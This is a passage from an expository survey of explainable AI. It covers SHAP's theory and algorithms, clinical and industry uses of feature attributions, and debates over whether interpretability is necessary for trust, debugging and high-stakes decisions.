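The field has clearly grown, but no single number measures its size, because the totals depend heavily on the search terms. The keyword "interpretable artificial intelligence" returned only 64 publications for 2024, and the newer term "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23. But in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) searched the Scopus database for papers that mention both "machine learning" and "interpretable" and found 8,097 for 2025 alone. A search this broad also includes papers that use an explanation method only in passing, such as a medical study with a chart of feature attributions.

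### Communities and what they count as a result

Jacovi describes communities in many disciplines that do not often interact or share venues. They also differ in what they accept as a contribution. Machine learning researchers typically present a new method and support it with a theorem or a comparison on standard data, as Sundararajan and colleagues did for integrated gradients. Researchers in human-computer interaction are more likely to start with the needs of a group of users and study how those users work with a system. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) finds that both groups want people to understand AI, but their different priorities sometimes lead them to talk past each other without realizing it.

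Legal scholars ask what explanation a decision-maker owes the person affected and whether a given method would provide it. Philosophers study what makes something an explanation, and a good counterexample to an accepted definition can count as a research result.

Researchers in formal logic aim to prove facts about the model. Some of them define an explanation as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. In the two-sensor alarm with both sensors on, "sensor 1 is on" is one such explanation, because the alarm will ring regardless of sensor 2. "Sensor 2 is on" is another. This approach does not divide the output between the sensors.

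In *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made an early check of how much explainable AI research drew on social science. They reviewed the reading list for that year's IJCAI workshop on explainable AI, which researchers in the field had helped compile. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no social science research on how people explain things, and only one had based its algorithm on such research. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, four had tested it with data on human behaviour. The sample is tiny, and Miller and his colleagues, who were arguing for more use of social science, call it "merely illustrative".

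Work on explainable AI sometimes left out related research in psychology and social science unintentionally. The machine learning survey *Explaining Explanations* (2018) discusses a human-computer interaction review that mapped 289 core papers and 12,412 papers citing them. The map included related areas of psychology and social science that the survey's own analysis had missed.

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian on a much larger search. Of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability, 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation involving people, and 128 of these (0.7% of the total) included a human study. This figure probably exaggerates the neglect, since a keyword search can miss studies that use other words, and a paper that proves a theorem or applies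 an existing method may not need participants. But even if the true share were ten times higher, more than 90% of the papers would contain no evidence about whether anyone understood the explanations.

In Jacovi's citation data, computer scientists working on explainable AI cited the field's psychology papers more often than psychologists cited computer science papers, so psychology had some influence. The reverse was true of medicine, where researchers mostly took methods from computer science. One article, *Accountable Algorithms*, received 44.4% of the citations to law. The percentages for the other law papers fit a total of only about 54 citations, from a collection of more than 5,000 papers. Ten works received 32% of the citations to philosophy, and several of these were general books and papers on causality.

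The field labels in these data are unreliable. For example, a technical paper on gradient methods appears among the most cited works in psychology. Jacovi also found that citations and co-authorship across disciplines were increasing, and that growth outside computer science was largest in 2016, 2018 and 2021.

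## SHAP: its theorem, its algorithms and its spread, from 2017

By 2017, a bank could explain a refused loan with LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation or one of several Shapley-based methods. These methods often gave different numbers for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that they all produce explanations of the same mathematical form, and that only one explanation of this form has three properties users should want. They called it SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and released software to compute it.

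### Six methods in one class

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, simple enough to read and accurate for a single prediction. Like LIME's surrogate, it takes a list *z*′ of ones and zeros that records which features are present. In their terms, an additive feature attribution method is one whose explanations have the form

*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ*z*′ᵢ.

The constant φ₀ is the starting value with no features present, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*. Each method also needs a rule that defines what a zero in the list means. Lundberg and Lee found six earlier methods that fit this form.

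| Method | Meaning of a zero |
|---|---|
| LIME | The word is missing from the text, or an average of neighbouring pixels replaces the image patch |
| DeepLIFT | The feature has its reference value |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The feature has the value 0 |
| Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression method | A model trained without the feature makes the prediction |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method | The prediction is an average over values from the training data |
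| Datta, Sen and Zick's input influence | Nearly the same as in the sampling method |

The form is a weak requirement, since any method that gives each feature one number and adds a constant can meet it, but it excludes explanations that report a joint effect of two features separately. Saliency maps are not among the six methods.

### What the theorem assumes

The three properties are:

- **Local accuracy:** φ₀ and the attributions of the features present add up to the model's output for the input being explained.
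- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from that input gets an attribution of 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its attribution does not fall.

Local accuracy corresponds to Shapley's efficiency axiom and consistency to Young's strong monotonicity. Lundberg and his colleagues later called the third property, missingness, trivial because every earlier method already had it. The theorem states that only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's equally weighted fit to the two-sensor alarm, for example, violates local accuracy because it predicts 1.25 when the alarm outputs 1.

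The theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function. The alarm's sensors get ½ each when compared with a silent alarm and ⅛ each when compared with the average over all inputs, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either answer. Lundberg and Lee state this condition, writing that the result holds "for a given simplified input mapping".

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the model's average output given the values of the features present, a conditional value function. This function is hard to compute, so several of their algorithms assume independent features and use a marginal value function instead. When the features are correlated, two programs can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction.

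The theorem also needs a condition that the paper omits. Young's proof requires symmetry, which means treating interchangeable features alike. Lundberg and Lee had assumed it in their 2016 forerunner, but in 2017 they described it as redundant. A counterexample is a rule that always adds sensor 1 first, giving it 1 and sensor 2 nothing. The attributions add up correctly, and each is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when all of that sensor's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. The rule has all three properties as printed but does not give the Shapley values. Adding symmetry rules it out, and few users would object to that condition.

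### Kernel SHAP

LIME fits its linear model by regression, with weights that depend on a width set by the user. Lundberg and Lee looked for weights that would make the same regression produce Shapley values. For *M* features, a coalition with *k* of them present gets the weight

π = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)],

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, the weights are as follows.

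| Features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each coalition | infinite | ¼ | ⅛ | ¼ | infinite |

An infinite weight means that the linear model has to match the original model exactly, both when all features are absent and when all are present. Among the other coalitions, very small and very large ones get the most weight, because they show what a feature does almost alone and when nearly all the others are present. LIME's weights instead decrease with distance from the original input.

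For the alarm, the exact matches require φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. Each of the two cases with one sensor on has a weight of ½, so the regression minimizes ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)². The solution is φ₁ = φ₂ = ½.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Alarm | Equally weighted fit | Kernel SHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

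Kernel SHAP corrects the fit at the baseline and at the input being explained, so the attributions add up to the rise in the output. It also removes LIME's kernel width, which could move the attributions anywhere between 0 and ½. In exchange, it fits the two middle cases worse, since no choice of weights could make a linear function match all four.

While preparing the paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that econometricians already had an equivalent result. A footnote cites Charnes and colleagues, who in 1988 derived the Shapley value as the solution to a constrained least-squares problem. The 2017 paper's new contribution was to connect this result to LIME and use it to explain models.

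In practice, Kernel SHAP runs the model on only a sample of the coalitions. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and another that used only three of its 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling to reach similar accuracy, because the regression estimates all the attributions together. The choice of weights also mattered. In Lundberg and Lee's 2016 tests on a ten-feature tree, LIME's standard weights reversed the direction of some effects.

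The structure of some models makes attributions easier to calculate. For a weighted sum of independent features, such as the made-up bank score, users can calculate them directly from the weights, with the average case as the baseline. For neural networks, the paper proposes Deep SHAP, which passes DeepLIFT's multipliers backwards but derives them from the Shapley values of small parts of the network. The result for the whole network is only approximate.

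### The sickness score and the prize

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's intuitions. They described simple models to participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide each model's output among its inputs.

Thirty people saw a sickness score that was 5 for a person with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a person with both, and 0 for a person with neither. They had to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. A symptom's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. The first symptom adds 5, and the second changes the score by 2 − 5 = −3. Each symptom comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

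Another 52 people read about three men who together won $1 for each question their best scorer answered correctly. The first man answered five, the second four and the third none, so they won $5. The third man never adds anything to the winnings, and the shares of the other two depend only on which of them is counted first.

| Order | Added by first man | Added by second man | Added by third man |
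|---|---|---|---|
| First man before second | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Second man before first | $1 | $4 | $0 |
| Average | $3 | $2 | $0 |

The most common answers matched the Shapley values: 1 and 1 for the symptoms, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee report that the answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

The sickness game is a weak test of the Shapley value in particular. The symptoms play identical roles, so any method that treats them equally and adds up to 2 gives each symptom 1. The prize game is a better test, since dividing the money in proportion to correct answers would give about $2.78 and $2.22. But it involves dividing money fairly among people, which is what Shapley's theory was for.

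Agreement with intuition shows that people find a division reasonable when they already understand the model. Users of explanations usually do not understand it, and the study did not test whether the attributions would help them predict what a model does. In the sickness game, the attributions could easily mislead them. An attribution of +1 suggests that the fever raises the score, but the score rises from 2 to 5 when a patient recovers from the fever and still has the cough.

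### The conference reviews

The conference published three reviews of the paper (NIPS, 2017). The first reviewer recommended acceptance and called the use of Shapley values to explain models "an excellent insight". But the reviewer called the claim that SHAP is a superior form of explanation "contentious" and wrote that the two games "have been chosen to favor SHAP".

The same reviewer gave the counterexample of a unit in an image network that outputs 0 unless the image closely matches some pattern. When it outputs 0, a person might say none of the pixels mattered, but SHAP may give positive values to pixels that fit the pattern and negative values to the rest. A two-feature version is a unit that outputs max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0. Its output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, but the Shapley values are ½ and −½. An engineer might want to know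 that one feature was suppressing the other, but a user who asks what produced the output may reasonably expect to be told that nothing did.

The reviewer also found that an algorithm for units that output the largest of their inputs gave the wrong result when the inputs had different reference values, and that the proof for Kernel SHAP was incomplete. According to a later note on the review, Lundberg and Lee had addressed these concerns. A second reviewer thought local accuracy might be too restrictive, and a third asked whether the theory could also cover gradient methods.

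### TreeSHAP

Kernel SHAP works with any model, but it is slow and its results vary with the sample. Lundberg's group developed an algorithm that solved both problems for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. It appeared in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) described it more fully.

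To find the worth of one coalition, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. If a split uses a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the feature's value. If the feature is not in the coalition, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. A direct calculation repeats this for all 2ᴹ coalitions. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once for all of them, recording what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size.

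For *M* features and *T* trees with up to *L* leaves and a depth of *D*, the computing time changes from order *TL*2ᴹ to order *TLD*². With 100 features and a depth of 10, a factor of about 10³⁰ becomes a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. They could add up the results for individual trees because of the additivity axiom.

Previously, the only attribution method specific to trees was one that Ando Saabas had described in a 2014 blog post. It follows the path of a case down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. Lundberg and colleagues show with two small trees how this can go wrong. Tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. Tree B adds 10 to the output for every patient with a cough, and it splits on cough first. A quarter of the cases fall into each leaf,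 so the averages are 20 and 25. For a patient with both symptoms, the attributions are:

| | Saabas: fever | Saabas: cough | SHAP: fever | SHAP: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Tree B | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in tree B, but its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25, which violates consistency. Two common global measures, the number of times a tree splits on a feature and the total improvement in fit from those splits, also rank cough below fever in tree B. Shuffling a feature's values and measuring the increase in error gives the right ranking.

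The group then showed tree A to 34 people on Mechanical Turk. As before, the most common answer was an equal division, which any method that treats the two symptoms alike would also have given.

TreeSHAP also made it practical to compute SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects with other features. When both sensors are on, the interaction values differ between the two alarm designs, although the Shapley values are the same.

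| Alarm rings when | Own effect of each sensor | Joint effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is on | 1 | −1 |
| Both sensors are on | 0 | 1 |

The entries in each row still add up to 1 (counting the feature's own effect twice), but a technician can now see whether one broken sensor would silence the alarm. With many features the full table becomes long, and most users see only the single number for each feature.

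### Explaining a whole dataset

The speed mattered most to people who wanted to explain every case in a dataset. One dataset in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) contains 10,745 visits by kidney patients and 333 features. The researchers estimate that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute precise attributions and more than three years to compute interaction values.

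Having an explanation for every case made new kinds of charts possible. In a SHAP summary plot, each feature has a row with a dot for each person. The dot's position shows the feature's attribution for that person, and its colour shows the feature's value. For a model that predicted deaths among 14,407 Americans, the plot showed that some abnormal medical measurements hardly mattered on average but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. A bar chart of averages would not have shown these large individual effects. A dependence plot shows one feature's attributions against its values. In this model, the same high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

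They also divided up a model's error instead of its prediction. Using 147,000 hospital procedures, they trained a model to predict how long each would take and simulated three years of use. Partway through, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the part attributed to one of the rooms changed sharply. The same technique revealed a previously unknown, temporary fault in the hospital's records. This is better evidence of usefulness than the fairness games, because the explanations led the researchers to a fault they could confirm independently.

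### Estimators for neural networks

Neural networks have no equivalent of TreeSHAP's shortcut. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a second network to output Shapley values directly, using the least-squares formulation from 1988 as the training objective. Once trained, this network explains an input in a single forward pass. On tabular and image data, Jethani and colleagues report accurate estimates and a speedup of orders of magnitude. However, the user has to train the explainer first, and its output does not show when it is wrong about a particular case.

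LeverageSHAP (2025) refines Kernel SHAP by changing how it samples coalitions. Such improvements are difficult to test on neural networks because the exact Shapley values are normally unknown. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits for each value.

In the alarm example, sensor 1's marginal contribution is always between 0 and 1, so its Shapley value is too. The algorithm then divides the coalitions into those without sensor 2, where sensor 1 adds 1, and those with sensor 2, where it adds 0. Each group has a weight of ½, so the Shapley value is exactly ½. For a real network, the algorithm keeps dividing the coalitions until the upper and lower limits on the value are close enough. If the network behaves almost linearly within a large group of coalitions, the algorithm doesn't have to examine them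 individually.

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with the standard exact method, which evaluates every coalition. The standard method was faster for up to 20 features, or about a million coalitions, but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP computed exact values for a dataset with 25 features in a median of 316 seconds. For a dataset with 60 features, it narrowed the values to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not reach exact values within the ten-minute limit. For three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no useful bounds.

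Measured against the exact Shapley values, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, while TreeMSR, another recent method, was erratic on neural networks. All of these algorithms take the value function as given, so computing Shapley values more accurately does not make them better suited to the user's question.

### Predicting low oxygen during surgery

Lundberg's group applied its approach early on to predicting hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood, during surgery. According to the University of Washington, anaesthesiologists had told the group that they were not satisfied with a bare prediction: "We want to know why." *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting system, Prescience, which learned from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The journal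 version is *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018).

In one example, Prescience puts a patient's odds of hypoxaemia at 2.4 times the normal level. It explains this figure as the product of 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for a low volume of air per breath, 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. An anaesthesiologist cannot change the patient's weight during the operation but can adjust their breathing.

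Five anaesthesiologists viewed recorded surgeries and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia, with help from Prescience on half the cases. The results below are areas under the curve, the probability that a case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than one without it (0.5 for guessing).

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoxaemia at any time during surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
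| Hypoxaemia in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with the system, but no group saw the prediction without its explanation, so the explanation may have contributed nothing to the improvement. The last column gives some reason to doubt that it helped. Lundberg and colleagues note that when doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations had helped them recognize the system's mistakes, one would expect doctors using Prescience to do better than Prescience alone.

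The recordings also contained far more hypoxaemia than ordinary surgery does, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The group extrapolated from these recordings to estimate that doctors could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that in October 2018 the team still planned refinements before hospitals could use the system. Wang, Song and Wang's *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesiology, but that clinicians had largely not adopted the prediction models at the bedside.

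### Why SHAP spread and who used it

SHAP suited the models many data scientists already had. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that four of the five most popular types of machine learning model involved trees, which often predict better than neural networks on tabular data. By 2018, two widely used programs for training such models, XGBoost and LightGBM, included TreeSHAP, so users could get attributions from the same software that trained the model. The charts were easy to paste into a report, and the uniqueness theorem gave users a reason for choosing SHAP that other methods lacked.

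As of March 2026, Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026) ranks the SHAP paper second among all papers from the 2017 conference. The ranking reflects influence on research and does not measure how many organizations use SHAP or how they use it.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and about 30 people from some 20 organizations that used them or might do so. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique in the second group, and Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution. Most of these organizations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average company.

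The main users were the engineers who built the models, and they used the explanations mostly to check a model before deployment. At one organization that analysed credit risk for financial institutions, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to make sure the model relied on the same features a person would. The organization had rejected LIME because its results did not match human intuition. Comparing explanations with intuition can expose an obviously bad model, but it can also lead analysts to reject a faithful explanation because it shows something unexpected.

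In three of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, including one for loan officers, explanations were judged by completeness, meaning whether the attributions add up to the output. Exact Shapley values always add up to it, so passing this test does not show whether a loan officer understands the explanation.

People affected by the decisions rarely saw any explanation. The credit-risk organization hoped to show them one eventually, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". That percentage leaves out the baseline, and a refused applicant could not use it to work out what to do next. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that explanations mainly served people inside the organizations, although the usual argument for explanations was transparency to outsiders.

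## The debate over what explanations are for, from 2016

Before SHAP appeared, Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers used "interpretability" for several different aims. Some wanted people to trust a model. Others wanted to find causes in the data, learn whether a model would still work in new conditions, inform a human decision-maker, or check that decisions were fair. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

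According to Lipton, people ask for explanations when the usual measure of a model, its accuracy on test data, leaves out something they care about. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to select productive staff ethically and lawfully, but ethics and legality are hard to write into a training objective. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he complains that researchers often offered an attractive picture as proof that a model was interpretable, without asking what the interpretation was for. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also calls for more rigour, through claims that an experiment could refute.

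Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the missing part of the objective "incompleteness" and distinguish it from uncertainty. An engineer tracking a missile may be unsure of its position but can calculate the margin of error, whereas a lender without a full definition of fairness cannot calculate how far its model falls short. An explanation may at least make that gap visible. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs an explanation. Machines that sort letters by postal code work without explanations, because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown the machines to be reliable.

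Six purposes recur in the debate.

| Purpose | What would count as success | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | People rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | Evidence of where the model fails, or a local explanation that exposes a bad reason |
| Debugging | Engineers find a real fault, and fixing it improves the model | Attributions, similar training cases or an interpretable model |
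| Scientific understanding | A hypothesis taken from the model survives an independent test | A global explanation of the patterns the model has learned |
| Contesting a decision | The person finds an error and gets the decision corrected | The recorded facts and the rule that the model applied to them |
| Advice on what to change | The person makes the change and gets a different decision | A counterfactual explanation limited to things she can change |
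| Accountability | An outsider can establish who is responsible and whether the system met its standard | Records of design and testing, with results for whole groups |

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed evaluating explanations at three levels. An application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and compares the explanation with a human-written one. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say which change to the input would change the output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal property, such as how few features an explanation uses.

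Under this scheme, Lundberg and Lee's sickness score was a human-grounded test, and checking that attributions add up to the output is a functionally grounded one. Functionally grounded tests depend on earlier experiments with people, since counting features is a sensible measure only if such experiments have shown that people do better with fewer of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, to show which tasks need similar explanations. Each cell would require its own experiment, and most would still be empty, given how few papers in Suh and colleagues' search included any human study.

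### Trust

Lipton points out that if trust means confidence that a model predicts well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and an explanation adds nothing. But in another sense of the word, a city might believe a crime forecast and still not trust it to allocate police officers, because the forecast doesn't account for racial bias in the data or for its own contribution to over-policing in some neighbourhoods. Trust can also mean a willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails on cases that people find easy, that is a reason to keep a person in charge even if the model's average accuracy is high.

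Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas being able to run the model on any chosen input is both necessary and sufficient. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to rely on the pacemaker. Shen wants developers to specify what they trust a model to do and on which data, and then to collect evidence of how it behaves on that task and data.

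This works best if someone can write the specification. Doshi-Velez and Kim were concerned with cases where nobody can. Shen concedes that interpretability helps in those cases, because a person may recognize that a model is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates. Shen would still prefer to work out the definition. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how many of our requirements we can turn into tests.

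### Debugging and the asthma rule

Caruana (2017) warns in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that accurate black boxes can be dangerous in medicine. His example is a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was very accurate, but a more readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, and fewer of them died. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needed treatment would have withheld the aggressive care that kept these patients alive. The network might have learned the same rule, so the team kept it out of clinical use.

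Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those patients had received the same treatment and the rule predicted their outcomes correctly. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) cite the case as a reason to verify systems by interpreting them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. One image classifier in the study recognized horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labeled it a horse. The researchers argue that such strategies often go unnoticed unless someone interprets the model.

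Shen replies that a bug is a fault in how a model maps inputs to outputs, so engineers can find it by running the model and can usually fix it by changing the training data or objective. Testing the horse classifier on images without the tag would have exposed its reliance on the tag, but someone would first have had to think of the tag, and a heat map highlighted it. Shen accepts that explanations are good at revealing failures. An engineer who knows that a model recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it can expect trouble with pictures that have no spoon. Explanations are much weaker evidence that a model works, because even dozens of sensible-looking reasons do not establish that it will perform well.

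### The 2017 NIPS debate

On 7 December 2017, four researchers publicly debated the motion that interpretability is necessary for machine learning, at a symposium of the NIPS conference in Long Beach, California. Caruana and Patrice Simard spoke for it, and Kilian Weinberger and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, spoke against it. The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list Caruana and Simard among the organizers.

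Caruana used the asthma rule to argue that people can find faults in a test only if they can interpret the results. LeCun answered that careful testing is what matters in the end. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and clinical trials proceed in stages so that researchers can stop them if too many patients die.

A staged trial might well have exposed the asthma rule, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk. LeCun's answer is more persuasive when tests are cheap and harmless. A program can play millions of games of Go without hurting anyone, whereas each new observation in a hospital comes from a patient. The NeurIPS symposium's programme, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, makes a related point about self-driving cars, whose developers need to understand mistakes that are serious but rare. Tests are more likely to miss these mistakes because they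 are rare.

Researchers were still divided several years later. In interviews for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho calls interpretability extremely useful but possibly unnecessary for building and deploying systems, while Melanie Mitchell calls it one of the most important challenges for deep learning.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana concedes that the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible and that the most intelligible ones are usually less accurate. Rudin denies that this trade-off holds in general, and argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

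Rudin's best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the secret risk score that ProPublica had investigated. Her group's algorithm produced a short rule list that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) calls the choice between accuracy and interpretability a false dichotomy and again uses COMPAS as an example.

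Rudin also argues more generally that when data are noisy, many different models predict almost equally well, and that if this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for every problem. Future arrests are also hard for any model to predict, so a complex model may be little more accurate than a simple one.

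*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) takes the opposing view that interpretable methods may not perform as well as deep neural networks. Shen accepts Rudin's result for predicting arrests but notes that transparent models have not matched the best performance in many other important applications. Images and text are the hard cases because a single pixel or word seldom means much by itself.

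Between a short rule list and a neural network there are models such as GA²M, which *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* discusses and Caruana helped develop. It adds up a function of each feature and of selected pairs of features:

*f*(*x*) = β + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

A doctor can view each function as a graph, notice that the one for asthma slopes the wrong way, and correct it. For the two-sensor alarm, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ reproduces all four on/off cases.

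In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. One of their examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Rudin says elsewhere that this model rated dangerously polluted air as ideal for outdoor activities. An interpretable model can also make a wrong prediction, but because this model was secret, outsiders couldn't find out why it was wrong.

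### Medicine's existing black boxes

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, draws the opposite conclusion from Rudin's. Doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin and lithium without understanding how they work, because studies showed that they worked. London argues that preferring less accurate models puts patients at risk. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), he concludes that medicine should settle the trade-off in favour of accuracy. Others add that human minds are opaque too. A radiologist's reasons for a diagnosis are also a post hoc explanation, as Lipton observes of human decisions in general.

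*Data over dialogue* points out that this argument assumes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If Rudin is right about a particular dataset, London's argument gives no reason to choose the black box. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a model depends on correlations that can change with the patients or their treatment, as the one behind the asthma rule would have. London himself requires evidence that a system works in the setting where doctors will use it.

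In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend thorough validation instead of relying on explanations of individual cases. A heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray led a model to diagnose pneumonia, but it does not show which feature in that part the model used. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the feature she would have looked for.

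### Idealizations and scientific understanding

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong in some respects, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that science also relies on models that are wrong in some respects. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, yet it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Fleisher argues that a surrogate model can likewise provide real understanding of a black box by leaving out what makes little difference.

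This is a good answer to the charge that simplified explanations are mere rationalizations, but it does not show that a given simplification is good. Physicists know roughly at which pressures and temperatures the gas law fails, whereas someone who reads a LIME explanation usually does not know when it fails. Rudin's objection also applies mainly to surrogates. The statement that an applicant would have got the loan with three fewer enquiries can be exactly true, even though it describes very little of the model.

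Understanding a model is only a step towards understanding the world. Lipton says that interpretation can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, but that an association may come from a cause nobody recorded. Even the weights of a linear model can mislead, because the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Shen adds that if a network has learned a shortcut, interpreting it yields the shortcut. Shen instead recommends writing competing hypotheses as models and seeing which fits new data best.

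### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain events to each other, and drew four main findings that he thought few AI researchers knew.

People's explanations are contrastive. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg write that a why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", although people often leave Q unstated. The contrast makes the question easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases, not every cause of P. In an attribution, the baseline corresponds to Q. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approved her, an approved applicant is therefore a better baseline than the average applicant.

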